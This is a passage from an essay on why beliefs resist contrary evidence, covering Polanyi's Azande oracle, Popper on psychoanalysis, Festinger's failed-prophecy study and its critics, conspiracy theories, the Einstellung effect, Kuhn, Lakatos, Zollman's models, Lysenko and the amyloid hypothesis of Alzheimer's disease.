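Polanyi's next source of stability is self-expansion, which lets adopters produce further explanations as they need them. He also called this "epicyclical", after the extra circles that astronomers once added to their models to match the planets' observed movements. The eight explanations for a contradictory oracle are one example. Another is the trial of a group of Polish resistance leaders in Moscow, where Zbigniew Stypułkowski alone refused to confess. The prosecution argued that his denial showed the other confessions were genuine, and so counted it as evidence against him. If a denial were evidence of guilt, a confession would have to be evidence of innocence, but the prosecutors treated both as evidence of guilt.

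The third source, which Polanyi called suppressed nucleation, protects a framework from rivals. A crystal cannot grow until enough molecules have come together to form a seed. Similarly, a new idea needs several supporting facts before it makes sense, but people come across those facts one at a time and dismiss each one because they have no theory that it fits. Azande treated the suggestion that benge was an ordinary poison in this way. Polanyi also mentions Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, who spent two days in September 1945 trying in vain to interest somebody in documents that proved Soviet atomic espionage. Chamberlin's geologist, who knows only the glacier theory, is in a similar position when he finds a sign of an old river valley.

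Polanyi accepted science and rejected the oracle, but he argued that scientific beliefs are stable for the same reasons as belief in the oracle. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius proposed that salts and acids partly split into charged particles in water, and that the split and unsplit portions settle into a balance described by a simple law. The law worked for weak acids such as the one in vinegar, but measurements of common salt and sulphuric acid contradicted it from the start. For more than thirty years, chemistry textbooks listed the discrepancies as "anomalies". Polanyi recalled his amazement when, in about 1919, he first heard someone suggest that they refuted the law. Chemists gave up the law only after working out another theory, based on the electrical forces between the particles.

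Polanyi's other case concerns findings that scientists dropped. From 1894 the British chemist H. B. Baker reported that extremely thorough drying could stop some very fast reactions. He sometimes dried his samples for three years, so when others failed to repeat a result, it was reasonable to suppose that they had not dried theirs enough. By the middle of the twentieth century, chemists had lost interest because the results no longer seemed believable, given what they knew by then about reactions. They had neither disproved the experiments nor repeated them. Polanyi compared their attitude to the Azande's refusal to try benge without the proper words.

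He concluded that scientists and Azande select facts by the same process, though he believed that scientists more often do it correctly. He did not think he could prove this from a neutral standpoint. Karl Popper, another philosopher of science, rejected the paper in a letter, and the two men had little to do with each other afterwards.

In *What makes weird beliefs thrive?*, Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014) offer a better answer than a declaration of faith. They accept that scientists are as biased as anyone and seldom refute their own favourite hypotheses, but argue that rivals are happy to do it for them and that scientific institutions reward honest reporting. The Arrhenius case fits this fairly well, since chemists kept publishing the numbers that contradicted the law, and anyone with a better idea could use them. In the story of the honey hunters, no one recorded the soothsayer's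 mistakes. If this is right, the same pattern of explaining away contrary results can be fairly harmless in one community and deadly in another, depending a good deal on who else checks the adopter's claims.

### Popper's two men at the river

As a young man in Vienna in 1919, Popper knew followers of Sigmund Freud and of Alfred Adler, who had broken with Freud and traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Both groups found their theories confirmed wherever they looked. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper illustrated this by imagining one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child.

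A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex, and that the second had achieved sublimation, the redirection of an impulse towards something worthy. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory could not explain. Followers of the two theories saw this as a great strength, but he came to see it as a weakness. He contrasted their theories with Einstein's, which predicted how far starlight would bend near the Sun. Astronomers tested that prediction during the eclipse of 1919 and could have found it wrong. Popper allowed that Freud and Adler might still have had real insights, as Boudry (2013) notes.

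The river example is not quite enough to make his case. Newton's laws explain both a stone that falls and a balloon that rises. This is no flaw, because a physicist who knows the weights and volumes can predict which will do what. The example counts against the analysts only if nothing they could have learned about the two men beforehand would have told them what to expect. Freud sometimes came close to admitting this. Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, a doctoral thesis on pseudoscience, points to Freud's view that healthy people have the same repressed wishes as neurotic ones and differ only in the amount of libido, or sexual energy, behind them. Freud wrote that analysts could not measure this amount and could infer it only after someone had fallen ill.

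The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued from 1979 onwards that Popper had misidentified the problem with psychoanalysis, because psychoanalysts did make testable claims. Freud held, for example, that paranoia comes from repressed homosexual feelings. If so, paranoia should become rarer where people have less reason to repress such feelings, which researchers can check. In 1915 Freud even published a case that seemed to contradict his theory, which required the imagined persecutor to be of the patient's own sex. A young woman had come to him convinced that a man was persecuting her.

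Freud knew, then, what would count against the theory. His decision to see the woman again is harder to judge. In the second interview he learned that an older woman at her workplace had figured in her earlier suspicions, and he decided that this older woman was the original persecutor. A careful doctor might well have asked for a second interview, but Freud apparently did so because the first had contradicted the theory. Someone who rechecks only the results that contradict a theory will overestimate the evidence for it.

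Grünbaum thought that psychoanalysts' real failing was their evidence, because patients pick up what their analyst expects and supply it, much as Barnes counted more flashes when he thought the voltage was right. This criticism is in some ways more hopeful than Popper's. It implies that a committed Freudian could find out that he is wrong by looking for evidence outside the consulting room, while Popper's implies that he has no way of finding out.

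### The flood that did not come

In 1954 the American psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter posed as believers to join a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, and watch its members when their prediction failed. Martin believed that beings from space had sent her messages warning of a great flood on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful the day before. No saucers came. Early on the 21st Martin announced a new message saying that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

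*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that committed members who had each other's support kept their faith, and that the group, which had avoided publicity, began telephoning newspapers and looking for converts. The case helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done, and they try to reduce it. One way is to persuade other people, since a belief feels safer when more people hold it.

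According to Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Festinger's research papers contradict the published account and show that the group had been seeking converts all year. In April and May, Martin wrote down messages telling her to spread the news. The three psychologists wrote in their book that none of the more than fifty editors and publishers who received a letter about the flood had printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did so in September. The psychologists' notes describe Martin's followers working hard to win over five teenage boys before the predicted date of the flood.

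Kelly also compares two visitors to Martin's house. In early December a man came to sell cemetery plots, and Martin and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book presents the salesman's visit as part of a quiet period and the sergeant's as an example of vigorous recruiting.

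Kelly identifies eight observers (the three authors and five paid assistants), although one assistant arrived only on Christmas Day. By the book's count, the group's Michigan branch had only eight heavily committed members. Martin took the arrival of so many strangers as a sign that the prophecy was true. One assistant invented a dream about a flood and pretended to write messages from space. Riecken became "Brother Henry", and Martin told him he was the favourite son of God.

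On the night itself, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why no saucer had come, and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her chief followers, went after him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead spoke at length about everything he had given up, and said he could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and said his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing the message about the light.

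So the famous recovery of faith came after a performance by one of the researchers. Laughead may have been sincere, and he had lost his job over the prophecy. But we can't tell from this case what he and Martin would have done if left alone.

Afterwards the group broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades, and her later followers collected her messages in 24 volumes, which contain no defence of the prophecy and no mention of the reprieve. Kelly concedes that some members kept their belief for several days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. Other researchers who looked for the pattern in the book mostly failed to find it. A Pentecostal group did not start recruiting after its predicted apocalypse failed to arrive, and a Baha'i group became smaller and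 less enthusiastic after a failed prediction. Jehovah's Witnesses survived several failed dates but won fewer converts after them. Scholars who thought such groups usually survive may have been misled by a selection effect, because dissolved groups are hard to study.

Kelly concludes that the authors knowingly misled their readers. The notes show that they knew about the early recruiting, so it is hard to believe they left it out by accident. Their treatment of the two visitors may have been more innocent, since people with a ruling theory sort facts this way without noticing.

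Martin and Laughead still believed in messages from space after the prophecy failed. Martin told the magazine that she had never expected a physical rescue, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Kelly counts these remarks as backing down, but they are also reinterpretations. By the standard of the 1956 book, only the prophecy matters, and they had abandoned it. But the larger belief matters more for judging whether experience can correct an adopter. They gave up the date but still believed in the beings who supplied it, which is roughly what an Azande household did when it threw out a bad batch of poison.

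### Five ways to save a belief

Evasions like Laughead's turn up in so many unrelated places that the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman tried to classify them. Their 2011 article distinguishes five types.

| Type of defence | What adopters do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting meanings | Read a vague claim in whatever sense fits, or weaken a bold one after it fails | When Christ did not appear in 1874, believers decided that he had returned invisibly |
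| Explaining after the event | Infer a hidden cause only from the result it is supposed to explain | A water diviner left his failures out of the count because his powers had not been working at the time |
| Conspiracy thinking | Treat contrary evidence as the work of the conspirators | A document that clears the suspects must be a forgery |
| Changing the rules of play | Reject the standard by which critics judge the belief | A healer holds that no trial can test a treatment tailored to each patient |
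| Invisible escape clauses | Appeal to a condition that nobody can check | Psychic powers fade when a sceptic is in the room |

Horoscopes show how shifting meanings can mislead people who are trying to be fair. A good horoscope contains statements that could come true in dozens of ways. When an event matches one of them, the reader assumes the astrologer meant that event all along and forgets the others that would have fit just as well. When nothing matches, the reader can interpret the statement more loosely or wait longer, so a prediction hardly ever counts as wrong. Boudry also quotes Evelyn Waugh's novel *Brideshead Revisited*, in which a convert to Catholicism supposes that if the Pope predicted rain and none fell, it would be "sort of raining spiritually".

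Boudry and Braeckman use the term "immunizing strategy" only for an argument brought in from outside to protect a belief. If the protection is part of the belief system itself, they call it an epistemic defence mechanism. In practice, the first often turns into the second. Parapsychologists may first have described psychic powers as elusive to excuse a disappointing experiment, but some now regard elusiveness as one of the powers' basic properties. People who expect the powers to be elusive aren't surprised by a disappointing experiment, so they miss a moment in which they might have thought again if they had needed to find an excuse.

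Such defences can also keep adopters from seeing what is in plain sight. An article from Saybrook University describes how the guru Rajneesh taught love but lived in an Oregon compound with watchtowers and a police force of 150 carrying semi-automatic weapons. His followers persuaded themselves that he had put the guns there to make them aware of their own aggression. No one need have designed this excuse to protect the belief, since beliefs without good excuses may simply lose their adopters sooner.

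### Agents who hide the evidence

Conspiracy thinking differs from the other defences because it follows directly from the belief. Anyone who thinks powerful people are hiding something should expect to find little evidence of it, and perhaps some false evidence against it. In *On Epistemic Black Holes*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2023) use "epistemic black holes" to mean belief systems built around intelligent agents who deliberately avoid detection. Conspiracy theories are the obvious examples, but Boudry and Hofhuis also find others. Their term is narrower than "intellectual black holes", which Law (2020) uses in *A Field Guide To Bullshit* for any belief system that draws people in and holds them captive, including homeopathy, which needs no hidden agent.

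Boudry and Hofhuis stress above all that such belief systems are arbitrary. Suppose a man believes that the mayor is poisoning the town's water. Tests find nothing, so he decides that the mayor has bribed the laboratory. His neighbour thinks the laboratory is poisoning the water without the mayor's knowledge. A third person suspects a foreign power of fooling them both. Clean test results fit all three theories, as would a forged report, so none of the three people can use the tests to show that the other two are wrong. Such theories therefore multiply, and anyone who settles on one has probably chosen it for some reason other than the evidence.

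Other philosophers reply that real conspirators do hide evidence. Brian Keeley pointed out in 1999 that anyone who strictly required falsifiable theories would have dismissed the early suspicions about Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, the secret American arms sales of the 1980s, and investigators might never have uncovered either. Philosophers known as particularists conclude that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, and that a self-sealing structure alone does not refute a theory. They add that people can protect any theory with enough auxiliary hypotheses, as the chemists did with theirs for thirty years.

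A claim of a cover-up can have evidence behind it. Shortly after President Kennedy was assassinated, the FBI agent James Hosty followed his superior's order to destroy a note from Lee Harvey Oswald. This gives people some reason to distrust the official investigation. But it is much better evidence that the FBI wanted to avoid embarrassment than that it helped to kill the president.

Particularists also doubt that most adopters are as closed to evidence as their critics suppose. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that short conversations in which an AI model offered evidence against the theory each person believed reduced that belief by about 20% on average. The effect lasted, and it appeared even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs. This suggests that they were not completely closed to evidence, although most of the belief survived.

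Boudry suggests that a conspiracy theory becomes unfounded once its supporters can rescue it only by making the conspirators superhumanly clever and powerful. That is sensible, but people disagree about how much power a given plot would take. The physicist David Grimes estimated that covering up the harms alleged by Andrew Wakefield, the former doctor who linked a childhood vaccine to autism, would require between 25,000 and 50,000 people. Wakefield answered that five had been enough. Grimes had counted everyone who worked for the large drug companies, most of whom would not have been involved, while Wakefield had left out everyone who would later have had to defend the false result. Wakefield also needs to explain why researchers in several other countries did not find the link when they looked for it, and each further explanation makes his theory less probable.

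### The feeling of having understood

Nguyen thinks such beliefs attract people because they give a feeling of clarity, which people take as a sign that they can stop inquiring. People have to stop somewhere, and Nguyen admits to not having checked the reliability of a new brand of children's vitamins or the background of a new doctor, both in a single week. The feeling is a reasonable guide because it often accompanies real understanding. It resembles the muscle burn of hard exercise. People who chase the burn often get fitter, but they can overdo it, since the best training includes plenty of rest and gentle work.

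When people rely on a signal, others can produce it without the thing it stands for. Nguyen used to choose spirits with plain labels, on the theory that small, serious distillers don't bother with graphic design. The rule saved a lot of time, but it also led Nguyen to overlook a very good local rye for years because the distiller's sibling was an artist. If enough drinkers followed the rule, marketing departments would start designing plain labels. A belief system can similarly give people the feeling of understanding without the understanding itself. When someone accepts a conspiracy theory, scattered events suddenly seem to fit together. They feel that they understand, so they stop looking when further investigation would help them most.

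Nobody has to plan this. Nguyen compares it to junk food, which a company can develop by trying different recipes and keeping whatever sells. People who spread theories may likewise drop the confusing parts and repeat the parts listeners enjoy, while still believing what they say.

Nguyen's argument is philosophical, and it includes no experiment to show that clarity has this effect. The dot experiment by Kaanders and colleagues gives it a little support, since participants looked more one-sidedly when they felt confident. Some former believers describe something similar. Polanyi quotes the writer Arthur Koestler, a former communist, who recalled that his mind had automatically altered everything he saw and heard to fit a pattern. Former believers may exaggerate how blind they used to be. Polanyi thought that while they still believed, they would have taken the doctrine's power to interpret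 everything as evidence that it was true.

If Nguyen is right, Bacon's advice to take extra care over satisfying ideas is hard to follow, because the satisfaction itself persuades people that they have been careful enough. A prediction is a better check. An analyst would learn more by writing down what he expects Popper's man to do than by waiting until the man has jumped into the river and then feeling that he understands him perfectly.

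## Whether commitment to a theory blinds scientists or helps them, 1942 to 2026

An idea can stop people from looking further even when it is correct. In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out a given amount of water with three jars. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The answer is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice:

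127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

The same recipe solved the next few problems. Then Luchins set one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The recipe still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the recipe used it again, while those who had not practised nearly always used the shorter method. In another problem, the jars held 28, 76 and 3 units and the target was 25. The recipe gives 42, so only the shorter method (28 − 3) works. Nearly two thirds of the practised group failed to find it, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

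When a familiar method keeps people from seeing a better one, psychologists call it the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. Luchins decided who practised the familiar method, so a selection effect cannot explain the difference between those who practised and those who did not. He also had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, but this helped only some of them.

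### Chess players who thought they were still looking

Experts can also miss a better idea because they already have a good one. For *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the quickest. One was a well-known five-move sequence, the smothered mate, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. According to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* and an earlier article in the same magazine, players who had spotted the smothered mate seemed unable to see the shorter win. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players found the three-move win, so they had the skill to see it.

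The researchers also tracked the players' eyes. Players said they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, conclude that the first idea directs attention towards information that fits it, without the player noticing. This complicates Chamberlin's advice to develop several explanations at once, because these players sincerely believed they were looking for alternatives.

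A bad idea is easier to set aside than a fairly good one. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) compared positions where the familiar move was good but not the best with positions where it was a blunder. When it was a blunder, all 17 experts and most of the 17 novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. If science works in a similar way, a theory that solves many problems adequately could make a better one harder to notice than a hopeless theory would.

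The puzzles took minutes, and the researchers chose positions in which the familiar idea would mislead players. In an ordinary game, a player who recognises a winning pattern is usually right to play it. Bilalić and colleagues point out that the mechanism that misled the players also lets people respond quickly in familiar situations.

### Kuhn's paradigms

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the American historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists learn much as Luchins's volunteers did, from solved problems. He used the word "paradigm" both for a solved problem that a scientific community treats as a model for solving others and for the whole set of theories, methods and standards that the community shares. A student who can recite Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration cannot yet solve many problems with it. She learns to apply it by working through problems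 about a falling stone, then a pendulum, until she sees that a new problem resembles one she has already solved.

This training makes what Kuhn called normal science possible. Researchers assume that a puzzle has a solution within the paradigm, which gives them the confidence to spend years on it. If they fail, their colleagues blame them and not the theory.

The same training can make it hard to see an anomaly, a result that the paradigm gives no reason to expect. Kuhn's example was Uranus. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star at least 17 times where Uranus must have been. One of them saw it on four nights in a row in 1769 without noticing that it moved. In 1781 William Herschel saw that it had a disc and announced that it was a comet, and several months passed before anybody suggested that it was a planet. Astronomers believed there were only six planets, but Herschel also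 had a better telescope than his predecessors, so their expectations were probably only part of the reason they missed it.

Kuhn did not think that scientists should be less committed. Newton's theory of gravity at first predicted only half of the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the Earth. For about sixty years the best mathematicians in Europe failed to account for the rest, and some suggested changing Newton's law. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was right and the earlier calculations were wrong. Scientists who abandoned a theory at every discrepancy would never do the detailed work that shows which discrepancies are serious. Kuhn added that only people who know precisely what to expect can tell when something has gone wrong.

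### How Lakatos judged tenacity

Kuhn's argument does not help a scientist decide whether a particular discrepancy can be resolved, as the one in the Moon's perigee was, or is a reason to give up the theory. The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to provide a test in 1970. He thought philosophers should assess research programmes, each a series of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions. A programme's supporters refuse to give up the core, so when a prediction fails they change the auxiliary hypotheses around it, which Lakatos called the protective belt.

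Lakatos argued that they need this freedom because even the best programmes begin with counterexamples. In 1815 the English doctor William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, did not fit. His supporters blamed impure samples, but chemists repeatedly purified chlorine without changing the figure. In the twentieth century, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout had been roughly right, but no chemical method his supporters knew could have separated the two kinds.

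According to Lakatos, a research programme is progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed. It is degenerating if its adjustments only accommodate facts already known. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

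Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, and he could not have told from the reasoning alone which planet was real. Each time, he risked being proved wrong by saying where astronomers should look, whereas the Azande took no such risk when they blamed bad poison for an oracle that contradicted itself.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos had set no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, as Prout's did after a century, so a scientist can never conclude from the test that he should stop. Lakatos accepted that a scientist may reasonably stay with a programme that is doing badly if he publicly admits how badly it is doing. But editors may then refuse his papers, and funders may refuse him money. The rule is therefore more useful to editors and funders than to a scientist who wonders whether his commitment has blinded him.

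### Zollman's stubborn scientists

A community may even gain from members who are slow to change their minds. The American philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2010 with a computer model in which scientists choose between two methods. Each scientist uses the method that seems better at the moment, then revises the estimate of its success rate in light of the results:

estimate = (*a* + successes) / (*a* + *b* + trials)

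The numbers *a* and *b* act like counts of successes and failures that the scientist saw before the study. Suppose a method works in 8 of 12 trials. A scientist who starts with *a* = *b* = 4 raises their estimate of its success rate from 50% to 12/20, or 60%. A stubborn one who starts with *a* = *b* = 40 raises it only to 48/92, about 52%.

A method produces results only while somebody is using it. If the better method has a run of bad luck and everybody hears about it, they may all switch to the other one, and then nobody collects the results that would bring them back. Zollman ran the model with success rates of 50% and 49.9%. Groups in which everyone saw all the results settled on the worse method more often than groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. When he made the scientists stubborn enough, groups that shared everything did best. But if scientists were stubborn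 and also saw few of each other's results, they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, and disagreement that never ended did not help.

The stubborn scientists in Zollman's model start with a strong opinion, but unlike most of the people in earlier examples, they give every result its full weight and keep testing the method they favour. The doctor who stopped ordering thyroid tests did neither. So the model supports sticking with an unpopular theory while continuing to test it, but not explaining results away.

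*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings. Hearing less from colleagues helped only when there were few scientists, each collected little data at a time, and the two methods were almost equally good. On easier problems, it only slowed everyone down. A real community seldom knows how hard its problem is, so it can't tell from the model whether it needs more communication or less.

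Zollman's historical example is also in doubt. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand people, but he had used a stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that this bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Zollman argues that researchers lost about thirty years because too many of them believed Palmer too quickly.

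For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched the English-language papers on ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Its early supporters had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their results. Meanwhile, surgeons were treating ulcers with some success by cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid. Like the smothered mate for the chess players, the acid theory may have worked well enough to discourage doctors from looking for a better solution.

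### After an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for this pattern in biomedical research. From 12,935 elite American life scientists, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The median age at death was 61.

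Research fields grow and shrink for many reasons, so a change after a scientist's death is weak evidence that the death caused it. The researchers therefore matched the dead scientists' 3,076 narrow subfields with 31,142 in which similar scientists were still alive. The matched scientists were close in age and had published in the same journal in the same year, and those papers had similar numbers of citations. The estimated effect of a death is the change in the dead scientists' subfields minus the change in the matched ones over the same period.

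After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. The number of this second group's papers that reached the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise. Most of the people who wrote the additional papers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere.

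A selection effect is an unlikely explanation for the increase, since scientists don't die because their field is about to change, and the increase also appeared after sudden deaths. But Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants, and did not measure what anybody believed. The dead scientists need not have been wrong, since the newcomers' papers mostly did not overturn earlier work. Few of them could have kept rivals out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the committees that judge grant applications, and another three had edited journals.

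Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a leading figure. The increase was larger where the dead scientist had been especially eminent, which fits this explanation, though they could not test the explanation as rigorously as the main result. If they are right, the study is evidence more of other people's deference than of great scientists' blindness. Earlier studies that compared older and younger scientists found little evidence that the older ones were slower to accept new theories. It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained, because the newcomers had moved from other subjects and published no more in total than before.

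### Lysenko and enforced belief

Soviet biologists faced far worse than pressure to defer to an eminent colleague. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, became famous around 1930 for chilling damp seeds before sowing, which he said would raise yields. He relied heavily on questionnaires from collective farms, whose managers had good reason to report success. He came to reject the genetics of his day and taught that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. In 1938 he became president of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, his most distinguished opponent, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

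Several geneticists still spoke against Lysenko at a meeting of the academy in August 1948. On the last day he announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of his critics recanted. They had seen no new evidence about heredity, so we can't infer from their recantations what they believed. Universities then dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching their subject. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, about 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership opposing Lysenko.

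Even Stalin did not accept all of Lysenko's report. The historian Kirill Rossianov found that Stalin edited a draft himself and ridiculed a claim that every science serves a social class, asking in the margin about mathematics. Stalin does seem to have believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

Lysenko also taught that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. From 1948 the state used his method to plant shelter belts on the steppe, sowing acorns in dense clusters, and many of the seedlings died. Foresters who knew better had to plant them that way anyway. Lysenko's biology may have been a cognitive hazard for Lysenko and for students who never learned any genetics. Many others had to obey the doctrine, and it led them to bad decisions without first damaging their judgement. Genetics returned to Soviet universities soon after Lysenko lost his last powerful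 patron, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1964. The doctrine would probably have lasted longer if private conviction had sustained it.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Scientists who doubt the leading theory of Alzheimer's disease may lose a grant, but they can publish their doubts. According to that theory, the amyloid hypothesis, a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain and sets off a chain of damage that ends in dementia. Medical News Today's *Alzheimer's* notes that most clinical research on drugs to change the course of the disease has targeted this protein, and that for decades the trials failed. Critics say the dominant theory used up money and talent while other explanations received too little of both.

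Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis have strong evidence from genetics. Rare mutations that affect how the body makes beta-amyloid cause Alzheimer's disease in middle age. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that beta-amyloid comes from, and they often develop the disease early. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a variant of the same gene that reduces amyloid production and protects its carriers. Because the disease cannot alter the genes people inherit, it is hard to argue that amyloid is only a by-product of it.

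The other main evidence comes from the antibodies donanemab and lecanemab, which remove amyloid plaques. Each slowed decline in a large randomised trial. The table compares the figures for both, from BioSpace's *CTAD 2026* (2026), with results for diranersen, an experimental drug that reduces a different protein, tau. All three trials measured memory and everyday functioning on an 18-point scale.

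| Drug | Target | Trial | Difference from the comparison group | Slowing of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | Amyloid | Phase 3, 18 months | 0.45 points | 27% |
| Donanemab | Amyloid | Phase 3, 76 weeks | 0.7 points | 29% |
| Diranersen, lowest dose | Tau | Phase 2, 96 weeks | 1.09 points | 38% |

The 0.7-point difference was a 29% reduction, so patients on placebo must have lost about 2.4 points and those on donanemab about 1.7. If decline is steady, treated patients were as ill after 76 weeks as untreated ones were after about 54, a delay of roughly five months. Critics doubt that this delay justifies the cost and the risks, which include swelling and bleeding in the brain. But Dag Aarsland, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told Medical News Today that the trials gave "unequivocal evidence" that a drug can slow the disease.

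The critics' best evidence comes from the same drug. An executive of its maker, Eli Lilly, reported in Psychiatric Times' *Developments in Donanemab With Brandy Matthews, MD* (2026) that more than three quarters of the patients had brain scans that looked free of plaque by week 76, and that most stayed that way for up to three years after they finished treatment. Removing the plaques should have slowed the decline far more if they were driving it at that stage, but should not have slowed it at all if amyloid had nothing to do with it, so the result counts against both of these simple theories.

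Defenders usually reply that amyloid starts the disease but that the later damage continues without it, so the patients received the drug too late. By Lakatos's standard, this auxiliary hypothesis is respectable because it makes a new prediction, that treatment should work better before symptoms appear. In 2023 researchers reported an early test in which about four and a half years of another antibody, solanezumab, had not slowed decline in people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. Defenders answered, correctly, that solanezumab does not clear plaques. This was known beforehand, but it means the trial settled less than people had hoped.

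Defenders also hope that clearing plaques faster will help. Psychiatric Times' *Trontinemab Shows Promise for Treatment of Alzheimer Disease in New Data* (2025) reports that a newer antibody brought 92% of patients below the threshold for plaques after 28 weeks. Larger trials have yet to show whether this slows patients' decline.

The tau result does little to decide between critics and defenders of the amyloid hypothesis. *New Diranersen Data at CTAD Mark Continued Progress Toward Combination Therapies* (2026), from the ADDF, a charity that funds Alzheimer's research, says that diranersen lowered tau without affecting amyloid. Critics could cite this as support, but most versions of the hypothesis place tau later in the same chain of damage, so defenders would also expect a tau drug to help.

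The trial is also weak evidence that the drug works. BioSpace reports that it missed its main goal, which was to show that the effect varied with the dose, and that the slowing of cognitive decline was not statistically significant. Only 60 patients received the dose with the best result, and picking the best of several doses afterwards tends to exaggerate an effect. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) quotes the neurologist Hanul Bhandari, who stresses that treated patients still got worse, only more slowly.

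Researchers have widened their search. The ADDF counts 158 drugs in clinical trials, nearly 75% of which target something other than amyloid or tau. However, the charity favours this diversity, and a count of drugs does not show where the money goes. Nobody knows what researchers would have found if they had spread their efforts this way twenty years earlier, or whether companies would have developed donanemab if they had given up on amyloid after the first ten failures.

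TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, a trial now under way, is a better test of the defenders' reply because it gives donanemab, which does clear plaques, to people without symptoms. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (September 2026) said the trial was still exploring whether early treatment delays the disease. If the defenders are right about timing, the drug should work clearly better in these volunteers than it did in people who were already ill. If it does no better, the defenders will need another auxiliary hypothesis, perhaps that even these volunteers started treatment too late.

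## Theories about people that change those who learn them, 1948 to 2026

People can change their behaviour when they hear a theory about themselves, whereas amyloid plaques build up in the brain in the same way whatever neurologists believe about them. If enough people change, the theory may become more accurate, as in Bostrom's example of corruption, or less accurate.

### The run on the Last National Bank

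The American sociologist Robert K. Merton illustrated this with an invented bank in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948). The Last National Bank is doing well in 1932 when its president notices factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows during working hours on a Wednesday. They have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so when enough of them believe the rumour and ask for their money, the bank fails, though it would otherwise have survived for years.

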